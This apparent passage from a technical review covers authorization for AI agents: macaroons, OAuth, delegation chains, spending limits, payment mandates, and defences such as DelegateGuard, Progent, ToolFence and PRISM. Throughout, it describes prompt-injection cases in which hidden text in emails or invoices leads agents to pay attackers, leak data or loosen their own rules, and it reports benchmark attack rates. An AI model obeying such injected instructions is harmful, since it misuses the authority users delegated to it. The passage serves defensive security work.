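To pay, the agent's software sends the first piece to the warehouse system, which decrypts it and looks up order 418 in its records. If the goods have arrived, the warehouse system issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, with the fresh key as its root key. The discharge might expire after a few minutes. The agent's software presents both macaroons to the payment service, which recovers the key from the second encrypted piece and verifies the discharge. The payment service and the warehouse system never need to communicate.

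The supplier's email, however convincing, no longer affects whether the payment goes through, because it can't produce a discharge. An attacker would have to get false information into the warehouse records. The software also ties the discharge to this macaroon before sending the pair, so that a fraudulent service that receives them can't reuse the discharge for something else.

### Cancelling a macaroon

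Since a macaroon is a string, a holder can copy it, and there is no function to switch off. The simplest remedy is to make macaroons expire quickly. Creating one takes so little computation that it could last only seconds. The payment service can also keep root keys in a database and delete a key, which disables the macaroon and everything derived from it. If the bookkeeping software derived credentials for ten agents from one macaroon, though, deleting its root key disables all ten.

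The agent's software can make one helper's access revocable by adding a third-party caveat that requires a recent confirmation from a revocation service. The helper then has to keep fetching confirmations, and its access ends soon after they stop. This adds an extra request each time, and payments stop when the revocation service is down.

### The cost of simplicity

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could also remove the macaroon's caveats. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because people can check them without being able to produce them. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version, but every handover needs a new key pair. On their test server, generating an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds, while computing an HMAC took about 3 microseconds. Newer signature schemes have narrowed that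 gap.

Older certificate systems such as SPKI/SDSI could already express delegation with restrictions, and Birgisson and colleagues claim no real advantage for macaroons over them except efficiency and ease of adoption. Macaroons have still faced obstacles to adoption. Madden (2024), in slides on the subject, lists reasons not to use them, including that they have no standard and that few people like the reference library.

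### OAuth scopes and token exchange

Most online services use OAuth 2.0 instead. When someone lets a scheduling app read their calendar, an authorization server gives the app an access token. The token carries scopes, which are labels, such as `files.read` or `email.send`, for broad kinds of access.

These labels contain little information about the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that `files.read` doesn't specify which documents an agent may read, for what purpose, or how many times, and doesn't end the access when the task is done. `email.send` doesn't name a recipient. A scope such as `payments.write` would give the invoice agent nearly as much power to pay as the director's account did.

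An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request a more exact permission, such as one payment of €1,250 to a named account. The payment service still has to interpret and enforce that description.

Another extension, token exchange, lets a program give the authorization server the token it holds and ask for one suited to the next program. The invoice agent's software could obtain a token that lets the translation helper read one document. The server's policy determines what the new token permits, so the token format doesn't guarantee narrower access as a macaroon's does. The server also has to be reachable for each handover, which gives it a chance to refuse.

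An exchanged token can record the chain of delegation, for example that the helper acts for the invoice agent, which acts for the director. But the token-exchange standard, RFC 8693, treats earlier actors in the chain as information only. A service bases its access decision on the user and the current actor, so an agent in the middle of the chain with very little authority doesn't limit the agents after it.

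Madden's slides suggest a compromise in which OAuth's own fields, such as scope, audience and expiry time, serve as macaroon caveats. The authorization server issues an ordinary-looking token that its holders can narrow. When a service checks with the server whether the token is valid, the server uses the earliest expiry time in the chain.

### Standards for agents

The Model Context Protocol bases its authorization rules on OAuth. Its June 2025 revision requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject tokens issued for other services. A server also may not pass a client's token on to another service. These rules prevent one kind of confused deputy, in which a tool server uses a token somewhere its owner never intended. They don't determine how much a token allows at the server it was issued for.

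Work on the longer chains was still at the draft stage in mid-2026. Surapani and colleagues describe a draft, AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, that treats an agent as a workload (a running program with its own identity) acting with delegated authority. Under the draft, systems should preserve information about the user for access decisions and audits. The Agent Identity Protocol, a research proposal, goes further by combining identity, narrowed authority and a record of each handover in one chain of tokens. The cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026 and asked for comments.

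Surapani and colleagues see these proposals converging on a chain that each step preserves and narrows, but they call this a shared intuition among a few early sources, not a settled consensus. They think the lack of a shared vocabulary is the harder problem. A token can carry a structured description of a task, but there is no widely adopted way to write "pay what we owe for invoice 417" that a bank, a file server and a mail provider would all interpret the same way.

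### Predicting where access can spread

Before allowing programs to pass access to one another, an administrator might want to know where it could end up. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in 1976 using the access matrix. Their model has a fixed set of commands, each of which checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or removes rows and columns. They asked whether some sequence of these commands could put a given right into a cell that lacks it.

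They proved that no procedure can answer this for every possible set of commands. Their proof constructs commands that make the matrix imitate an arbitrary computer program. The right appears in the new cell only if the program stops. A procedure that could always predict the spread of rights could therefore predict whether any given program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

This result shows how easily a designer can write rules whose consequences nobody can compute. People often read too much into it, however. Miller and Shapiro point out that the question can still be answered for some systems, and they cite at least three protection systems for which researchers have answered it.

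The take-grant model, from the same period, has rules simple enough to avoid the problem. It represents programs and objects as points in a graph, and rights as arrows between them. A program with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a program with a "grant" right can give the other any right of its own. Programs can also create new objects and drop rights. An algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a program could ever obtain a given right.

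When all the points are active programs, a program can obtain a right if and only if another program already holds it and a path of take and grant arrows connects the two. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because cooperating programs can create a new object and use it to pass rights against an arrow's direction.

The test assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. This assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary bookkeeping code but more suitable for a language model that reads strangers' email. The test also covers only permissions, not authority.

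If each handover can only narrow a grant, the upper bound on authority is much easier to find, because no program further down the chain can have more than the first grant gave.

### Agents that hire agents

Limits on authority often get lost when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains hidden text requesting a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the finance agent has a valid credential for payments. The payment service accepts the credential and pays, because it has no way to detect that the user asked only for a summary.

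Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes to base the decision on the whole chain. If $A_0$ is what the user may do and $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the permissions of the agents that follow, the last agent's effective authority is the intersection:

$$E_n = A_0 \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

Expired permissions don't count. Adding another agent can only leave the intersection unchanged or make it smaller.

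Suppose the finance director may read invoices, pay suppliers and read the payroll, while the invoice agent may only read invoices and pay suppliers. The invoice agent calls a checking agent that the company also uses for salary questions, and which may read invoices and the payroll. In this chain, the checking agent can only read invoices, because that is the only permission all three share. If the file server checked only the latest caller's permissions, an instruction hidden in an invoice could get the checking agent to fetch salary figures.

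When each agent gets its access only from the one before it, and each handover narrows that access, the intersection of their permissions is whatever the last agent received. The intersection needs to be calculated when agents also have permissions from elsewhere, as the checking agent does.

An agent can still misuse authority that everyone in the chain has, so Tallam's claim that the intersection rules out the confused-deputy problem structurally is too strong. Applying the intersection to every program would also block legitimate work. Tymshare's compiler had to write to its statistics file, which its users could not access. Intersecting its permissions with the user's would have protected the billing records but also stopped the compiler from recording statistics. Some programs exist to do something their callers may not do directly, as the bookkeeping software does when it creates `pay_417`.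 Such programs need authority of their own for a fixed purpose, and the intersection should apply to the rest.

Intersections don't add up what several helpers do, either. Ten helpers with a limit of €1,250 each could spend €12,500 between them.

Tallam tested only the core that makes the decisions. It narrowed authority correctly in every trial, and each decision took a few microseconds. The argument for the full design is informal, and Tallam leaves a test with live agents to future work.

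### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with language models. The system is an enforcement point outside the model that keeps a table of capabilities. Each capability records its holder, its purpose, the data labels it covers, the operations it allows and the destinations to which data may go. It also records how many further levels of delegation remain and whether it has been revoked.

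In DelegateGuard's leading example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. The agent may read and change the text, send it to the user or to internal systems, and delegate. It delegates the formatting of the summary to a second agent, which may only change the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the formatting agent to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks this because the address isn't among the formatting agent's permitted destinations, but the summary still reaches the user.

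A new capability must fit inside its parent's purpose, labels, operations and destinations, and must have fewer levels of delegation left. An attempt to create one with a destination its parent lacks fails before the new agent can use it. Revoking a capability also revokes everything derived from it, which matters because agents often queue work, and a helper may start an hour after the user has cancelled the task.

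In the first test, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks across five office workflows and allowed all 45 harmless counterparts. Tran-Truong and colleagues rightly call this a check that the program follows its specification, because each attack involved a request outside the grant. They ran the same kind of check on 517,401 emails from the Enron archive, again without an error, but the software doesn't read the emails' text, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle harder cases.

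They then put two small open models in the formatting agent's position. Qwen2.5-7B requested what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 attacks, and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard stopped every request. Larger models might make fewer of these requests.

DelegateGuard was less effective in longer conversations. Qwen leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard, while all the harmless tasks still succeeded. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read. Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so every attacked code review leaked data. The overall rate of 20% mainly reflects that one workflow in five had a public destination.

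Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness goes beyond their own software. A check that ignores content cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret if the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination are the same, so stopping the leak requires examining the content. A monitor they tried, which blocked any message containing the secret, stopped every leak in a set of 26 attacks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

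A plain list of allowed destinations leaked data in the same 3 of those 26 attacks as DelegateGuard, so capabilities gave no advantage on that measure. DelegateGuard also blocked ten further attempts that the list permitted. In five, an agent tried to use its access after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

Blocking the five attempts with the wrong data depends on accurate labels. In the intended design, the software that fetches an email or file attaches its label, and agents cannot remove it. But in the set of 26 attacks, DelegateGuard relied on labels that the agent itself declared, so a manipulated agent could declare none.

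DelegateGuard also relies on the software that creates the first capability to set the right permissions. In one experiment, Tran-Truong and colleagues left the checks unchanged but added a single outside web address to that capability, as a developer might for convenience. Thirty of the 45 attacks then succeeded, and DelegateGuard stopped only the 15 that relied on revoked access. Some other mistakes made the capability too restrictive. Leaving out the permission to send, for instance, let no attack through but blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

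## Limits on amount, number and time

The access matrix records whether a program may do something, but not how often or how much. An agent with permission to send email can send one reply or ten thousand advertisements, and its cell in the matrix is the same in both cases. A permission to act once limits the damage to the worst single action. Without a limit, the damage depends on how fast the agent works and how soon somebody notices. (Counting is no help when one action does all the damage, as with the deletion of PocketOS's database.)

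### Meters and space banks

KeyKOS, the capability operating system that Hardy's company built, had limits on quantity from the start because it came out of a business that sold computer time. According to Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, Tymshare began developing it in 1975 to provide more accurate accounting than any existing system offered, uninterrupted service, and enough security for customers who distrusted each other.

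A KeyKOS program cannot run without a capability for a meter, which holds a counter of processor time. When the counter reaches zero, the program stops and the core of the operating system calls another program, the meter's keeper (Hardy, 1985, *KeyKOS Architecture*). The keeper can add time and restart the program, or leave it stopped. An ordinary meter capability lets a program use time but not add any. Adding time requires a stronger capability, which the keeper receives with the call.

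A program can also create smaller meters under its own and give them to other programs. Each meter sits under another, except the top one, which covers all the time from the present onwards. When a program runs, the time it uses counts against its own meter and every meter above it. If a program with ten seconds left creates three meters of ten seconds each, the programs that receive them can use at most ten seconds in total, because the meter above them then runs out. Copying a meter capability doesn't create more time either, because all the copies refer to the same meter, which holds the count.

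Space banks limit storage in a similar way. A program gets pages of 4,096 bytes from a bank and can return them. In an example from Bomberger and colleagues, a department that has paid for a megabyte of storage gets a capability for a bank with 256 pages. The department can set up smaller banks under this one, each with its own limit. When a program returns a page, every capability for that page stops working, so nobody can keep using storage that now belongs to someone else. A single request to a bank can reclaim every page anyone has taken from it.

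Unlike storage, processor time cannot be used again. The same is true of payments and emails, so a limit on them has to count all those the agent has already sent.

### Limits that require a count

Some limits can be enforced by looking at one request. Others depend on what happened before:

| Limit | What the enforcement point must know |
|---|---|
| No payments after 31 October | The current time |
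| Only supplier 88 | The payee in this request |
| At most €1,250 per payment | The amount in this request |
| At most €10,000 in total | All earlier payments |
| At most 20 emails | The number of emails already sent |
| One payment a month | The date of the last payment |

Any number of servers can enforce the first three limits without communicating with each other, so those limits work well as macaroon caveats. To enforce the last three, every server that accepts the credential needs access to the same record.

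A helper bound only by the first three limits could pay supplier 88 €1,250 every second, or €4.5 million in an hour.

A payment service must check the remaining allowance and subtract the payment in one uninterruptible step. Otherwise, if €1,250 remains and two requests for that amount arrive together, the service could read the allowance twice, approve both requests and pay €2,500. The `pay_417` code could overpay in this way if two parts of a program can call it at the same time. However, it subtracts the amount before contacting the bank, so a failed transfer uses up the allowance and cannot lead to a second payment.

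### Three sub-agents and €10,000

Suppose the invoice agent may spend €10,000. It starts three sub-agents, each of which pays through a different bank, and gives each one a copy of its credential. Each bank keeps an accurate count and stops paying at €10,000, but the sub-agents can still spend €30,000 between them. If nobody adds up the spending across $n$ copies of a credential with a limit of $L$, the real limit is $nL$.

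The company could set up a central counter that each bank would have to check before paying. KeyKOS could count this way with little overhead because a single operating system controlled the processor and measured all its use. Three banks would need a separate service, and every payment would have to wait for its response. If the service went down, the company would have to stop payments or let them continue uncounted.

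It could instead split the money in advance and give the sub-agents €5,000, €3,000 and €2,000. The banks then don't need to communicate, and the total can never exceed €10,000. But suppose the first sub-agent's bills come to €1,000 and the third's to €2,500. The third can't pay all its bills, even though the first has €4,000 left over.

A compromise is to give each sub-agent a smaller amount and refill it. Each might start with €1,000, while the central counter holds back €7,000 and releases more on request, much as a KeyKOS keeper adds time to a meter. If the connection fails, the sub-agents can keep working with what they have, and at most €3,000 is stuck with sub-agents that don't need it. Smaller amounts leave less money stuck but require more requests. The counter must refuse further requests once the €10,000 is gone, since a keeper that always adds more imposes no limit.

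### Credentials that expire in mid-task

Expiry is the easiest of these limits to enforce, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential can remain valid after the task is finished or run out halfway through. If the invoice agent records a bill as paid and its payment credential then expires before the transfer, the supplier gets nothing and the ledger is wrong.

A KeyKOS program whose meter runs out can continue from where it stopped once it gets more time. An agent whose credential expires usually gets an error and has to request a new one, and whoever receives the request may not know what the half-finished task was for. Very short credential lifetimes can also weaken security. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many renewal requests tire people out and encourage them to grant broad, lasting approval.

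### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases that agents make on people's behalf. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the other parties to treat the agent as a potential attacker. An agent needs a mandate, a signed statement of what it may buy and how it may pay.

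Suppose someone wants a particular pair of sneakers but won't be available when they go on sale. The agent drafts open mandates, which list the conditions for the purchase and the payment. The user reviews and signs them on a trusted screen that no language model controls. When the agent finds the sneakers, the merchant signs the shopping cart, and the agent signs closed mandates for that exact purchase. The company that provides the payment credential compares the closed payment mandate with the user's conditions before releasing a payment token. The merchant compares the cart with the conditions for the purchase. Both must use conventional code for these checks, even if they use language models elsewhere.

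An open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so, unlike a macaroon, it is useless to a thief who lacks the matching private key.

A sample authorization in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* permits the purchase of one pair of a named sneaker model from one merchant and expires after an hour. The specification recommends the shortest lifetime that gives the agent time to finish.

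A much vaguer sample from an earlier version of AP2 described the purchase as "some cool red shoes in my size" and left the lists of merchants and products empty, although it set an expiry time and required that the purchase be refundable. Conventional code cannot check whether a product is "cool". Version 0.2 requires each new type of condition to come with a procedure for checking it.

AP2's payment conditions can restrict the payee, amount and payment date, which the company that releases the payment token can check from a single request. They can also set a total budget or a maximum number of payments. To enforce these, the company has to track earlier uses of the same open mandate. One example in the documentation allows one payment a month, up to twelve times.

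The rule against spending the same mandate twice is weaker. According to AP2, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This relies on the agent to follow the rule, although the specification treats it as a potential attacker and a manipulated agent could ignore the rule. The company that releases payment tokens can protect itself by recording each single-use mandate it accepts and refusing to accept it again. If two such companies accept the same mandate, they need a shared record, for the same reason as the three banks.

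Version 0.2 does not cover delegation between agents, so it has no rules for dividing a budget among sub-agents. The invoice agent might also have to wait before it can pay by bank transfer, because AP2 began with payment methods such as cards, and support for real-time transfers is planned for later.

### What several agents can do together

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorizing agents and identify two main unresolved gaps, which are limits on combined effects and enforcement while the agent is running. Much of their discussion concerns information, such as facts an assistant could infer by combining someone's calendar, location and email, but the problem also applies to payments and messages. Surapani and colleagues report that the large cloud providers' access systems can restrict which kinds of tool an agent calls, but do not check whether a call is safe given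 earlier ones.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a method for finding dangerous combinations of permissions before the agents run. It represents the agents as points in a graph. An arrow from one agent to another means that the first could influence the second, either by writing to something the second reads or by exchanging messages with it. An agent's "effective autonomy" is then everything that it and the agents it can reach along the arrows may do:

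$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V\ \text{reachable from}\ U} A(V)$$

Here $A(V)$ is the set of actions agent $V$ may take, and agent $U$ counts as reachable from itself.

Tallam's rule for chains of agents takes the intersection of their permissions to determine what an agent should be allowed to do on a user's behalf. Parisel takes the union to estimate what a manipulated agent might achieve through others. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that an agent can use every permission of any agent it can influence. The method is much like tracing every chain through the access matrix to find an upper bound on authority. Much of Parisel's theory is already part of least authority, though Parisel presents it as a generalization of least privilege.

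The method includes an arrow only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two resources is

$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. A smaller $D$ means that the resources are further apart. In Parisel's example, an invented company with ten agents, the smallest unit that contains both finance and engineering is at depth 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, resources in the two departments are about 0.22 apart, which is also the threshold for an arrow. Two equally sensitive resources in different parts of finance are only about 0.05 apart.

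In one of the example's dangerous combinations, an agent requests a release and also supplies the evidence that a second agent uses to decide whether to approve it. The first agent can't approve its own request, but it can influence the decision. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss this. Parisel intends the graph to help find cases that deserve a closer look, and doesn't claim that every path in it would work as an attack.

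The method wouldn't catch the three sub-agents that can together spend €30,000. If they have access only to finance resources, they are too close to have arrows between them at this threshold. Lowering the threshold could add the arrows, but the union would still show only that the sub-agents can make payments, because it doesn't add up amounts. To find the €30,000, the company would have to add up the spending limits of all the agents that the same malicious email could influence.

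## Working out how much authority a task needs

Every limit described so far depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. For invoice 417 that was easy, because the company's records listed the payee and the amount. If the director tells the agent to "sort out the complaints from our Polish suppliers", no record lists the files, messages and payments the job will require, so a person or a program has to work out which permissions to grant.

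### From roles to tasks

Most organisations avoid this work by assigning permissions to roles. For example, everyone in accounts can open the ledger and the payment system, whether or not their current task requires it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, calls this a compromise that organisations made because setting permissions for each task was infeasible when people did the work. An accountant does many small jobs in a day and writes few of them down, so an administrator would have little to base the permissions on.

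An agent usually receives its task as text before it starts work, so software could read that text and choose permissions to match the task.

Whoever chooses can make two errors. If $R$ is the set of permissions the task requires and $G$ is the set the agent gets, then

$$\text{overshoot: } G \setminus R \neq \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{undershoot: } R \setminus G \neq \varnothing$$

A grant overshoots when it gives the agent authority it doesn't need and could misuse. It undershoots when it withholds authority the agent does need, so the task fails or somebody has to step in. A single grant can do both, for example if the agent needs access to the order archive but gets access to the payroll instead.

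Noyan used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments, 500 to train a small language model and 100 to measure both errors. Each task's label listed which of fifteen permissions it needed, and each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 for its risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total weight, compared with giving every agent all fifteen. Adding the small model, which predicts the permissions a task needs from its wording, raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

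On the 100 test tasks, the small model granted too much in 23% and withheld something necessary in 21%. A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. Requiring more confidence before each grant reduces unnecessary grants but increases the number of necessary permissions withheld. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a standard for a system that blocks tasks in a real company, which included withholding necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the standard at any setting.

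### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Researchers have tested several ways of setting an agent's permissions on AgentDojo, a simulated set of online accounts for office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the original version, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Later versions have more than 900 test cases. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might want a summary of unread emails while the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside server. The attacker's instruction is placed where outside text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email.

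After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether money has moved or an email has gone out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on a language model as the judge. The attack-success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. Task success is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, and researchers measure it both with and without attacks. A defence needs good figures on both, because blocking every tool call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from doing any work.

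A defence can also have a low attack-success rate while missing every attack that misuses the expected tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) divides AgentDojo's attacks into 524 that bring in a different tool from the one the user's task calls for and 85 that use the expected tool but change an argument, such as the recipient of a payment. A defence that stopped all the tool-changing attacks and none of the argument-changing ones would have an attack-success rate of at most 14%.

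### Why permission to use a tool is too coarse

Those 85 attacks are the ones to worry about for the invoice agent. Suppose the rule for "pay today's invoices" allows only `read_mail`, `read_files` and `send_money`. The agent needs all three to do its job. The payment requested in the hidden paragraph needs only `read_files` and `send_money`, so the rule allows it.

The attacker's payment and a legitimate one use the same tool and can be for the same amount. Only the recipient differs, so the rule has to specify the recipient, as `pay_417` does.

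*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) shows how little limiting an agent's tools can achieve. The system it tests, AgentWarden, sorts each session into one of six types, such as summarising or email, and gives the agent only the tools for that type. For summarising, it removed 73% of the tools. Yet across 949 AgentDojo cases, it lowered the attack success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%, and in banking the rate stayed at 92.4%.

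Sidik and Rokach explain that the attacks arrive in the text that tools return, whereas AgentWarden governs the calls an agent makes. But AgentDojo mostly scores an attack by its effect on the accounts, which an agent can affect only by calling tools. The successful attacks must therefore have relied largely on tools that AgentWarden left available.

### Progent and rules about arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a language for rules that cover arguments as well as tools. A rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, and can require an argument to have an exact value or match a pattern. An enforcement point checks every call, and blocks any call that no rule covers. In simplified form, the rules for one invoice might be:

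```text
allow read_mail(folder = "invoices")
allow read_files(path = "orders/417.pdf")
allow send_money(recipient = "supplier 88", amount = 1250)
```

People can write such rules by hand, and Progent's guarantees originally depended mainly on how well they did so. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this reliance because hand-written rules are prone to error. Progent could also use a language model to write and update the rules, but the paper also warns that an attacker's text in a tool's output might lead the model to loosen them.

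In the current version of Progent, a language model writes the rules by default, and a separate check handles changes that loosen them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rule allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may be misled into proposing a rule that allows this.

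Before any update takes effect, an SMT solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) compares the old rules with the new ones. If the old rules already permitted every call that the new rules allow, the update applies automatically. Otherwise, it expands the agent's access and needs approval. Replacing one permitted payee with another must count as an expansion, even though the number of payees stays the same.

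On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, another collection of attacks on agents, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful as before. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

The solver can check whether an update adds access, but not whether the user would want it. In the example, both the Slack tools and the forwarding rule came from text in an email, and the approver has to accept one and refuse the other. Progent can send updates that add access to a person, refuse them all or approve them all. Refusing them all would stop the agent from finishing Alice's list, while approving them all would allow the attacker's rule.

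### MiniScope and the permissions that services already have

Online services have already sorted their functions into permissions called OAuth scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses those scopes so that nobody has to write rules for each task.

MiniScope groups a service's tools by scope and ranks scopes that cover more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a list of the tools it plans to call, MiniScope uses integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising over whole-number choices, to find the smallest set of permissions that covers them. The user approves any new permissions, as phone users do when an app asks for the camera. MiniScope then checks each call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

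Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Commercial language models asked to choose the smallest set of permissions reached only 70 to 83% optimality, and open models 20 to 34%. Using MiniScope's calculation, the researchers also found six real connections between agents and services that had more access than needed. MiniScope added at most 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate at which users had to confirm permissions ranged from 18 to 60%, depending on the kind of user.

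MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions exactly, but it starts from a plan written by an untrusted agent. If a hidden instruction has already changed the plan, MiniScope finds the smallest set for the attacker's version, and the user has to notice the change. The number of tools in a scope is also a rough measure of danger, since a scope containing only `send_money` could do more harm than one with a dozen tools for reading a calendar.

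MiniScope can't restrict an agent more precisely than the services' scopes allow. Zhu and colleagues state that it does not directly stop an attacker from causing extra calls within a scope the user has granted. The smallest scope that includes `send_money` would normally let the invoice agent pay anyone.

### Conseca and rules from trusted input

If a language model writes the rules, an attacker may try to mislead that model as well as the agent. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, reduce this risk by keeping outside text away from the model that writes the rules. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context the developer trusts, such as the date or folder names. The model writes a rule for each tool, with a human-readable reason, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

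Suppose Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. Conseca might let the agent send mail only from Alice, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. Conseca would forbid deletion, because the task doesn't require it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Rules | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
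|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 |

They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems to an employee. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The trial was small and used made-up accounts, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call its results preliminary.

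Hiding outside text from the rule-writer also hides information it may need. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the necessary permissions depend on an email that the rule-writer must not see. In such a case, Conseca can forbid too much, or allow so much that it also permits the attacker's request.

### ToolFence and the source of each argument

ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built, also writes its rules from the user's request without showing the model any outside text. But a rule can specify where an argument must come from, even when its value is not yet known. There are three possibilities:

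- The argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- It must appear in the output of a particular tool during this session.
- The agent may choose it freely, because it carries no authority.

If the director writes "pay €1,250 to supplier 88", ToolFence allows one call to `send_money` with exactly that recipient and amount. A call with the attacker's account fails, and so does a second payment to the supplier.

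The director is more likely to write "pay today's invoices" without naming a recipient, so the recipient has to come from a tool's output. A rule that accepts any account number returned by `read_mail` would also accept the attacker's, so the rule has to require an account number from the company's protected supplier records instead.

When the agent needs a permission that the first set of rules left out, a second language model reviews the request. If this model approves, the agent must make the call again, and the enforcement point checks it against the new rule.

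The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to zero with Alibaba's Qwen3-max. Task success fell from 66.3% to 64.3% without attacks but rose from 55.2% to 62.1% under attack. None of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with the three other models either.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed, using the ASB attacks and another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add permissions during a task, attack success barely changed, but task success under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the agent's 40.1% with no protection. The initial rules evidently left out a good deal that the tasks needed.

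In a further test of ToolFence, Li and colleagues labelled 285 proposed calls as unauthorised. Limiting the tools alone stopped only 31 of them, and checking where arguments came from stopped another 23. Most of the rest were calls the researchers had added, which repeated an earlier action or came at the wrong stage of the task. Limits on stage and number of uses stopped 226 of these remaining calls. Five unauthorised calls got through, and ToolFence refused none of the 227 legitimate calls.

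### PRISM and learning from trial runs

The methods above infer what a task needs from its wording, from the agent's plan or from what the agent finds along the way. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find out by experiment. They run a task in a sandbox, a simulated environment that they can reset, then take away a tool and run the task again. For a task $\tau$ and a set of other available tools $S$, the necessity of tool $t$ is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

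$$N(t \mid \tau, S) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid S \cup \{t\}, \tau] - \Pr[\text{success} \mid S, \tau]$$

In one example from Luo and colleagues, an agent has to find out why a software release failed and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the one for creating reports cut it to 8%. In 31% of unrestricted runs, the agent also used a command line to search the logs. A system that learned from past use would probably have kept this powerful tool, but when they removed it, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often as before.

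The set $S$ matters because tools can substitute for each other. If an agent has two ways to read the logs, it can still complete the task without either one, but not without both. Testing every combination would take too many runs, so PRISM does 512 runs per benchmark and trains a model to predict the remaining results. The model was right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, and 81.4% when most were.

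PRISM then groups tasks with similar needs into roles, which brings back the old approach but with roles based on what tasks require. It also prunes each role to limit how many dangerous tools an attacker could reach from any one tool. A separate model assigns each new task a role. When the model's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user must confirm any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

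Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, averaging results over four models. The number of tools per role fell from 45.7 to 9.9, while task success fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. On 486 AgentDojo attacks, the share in which the agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%.

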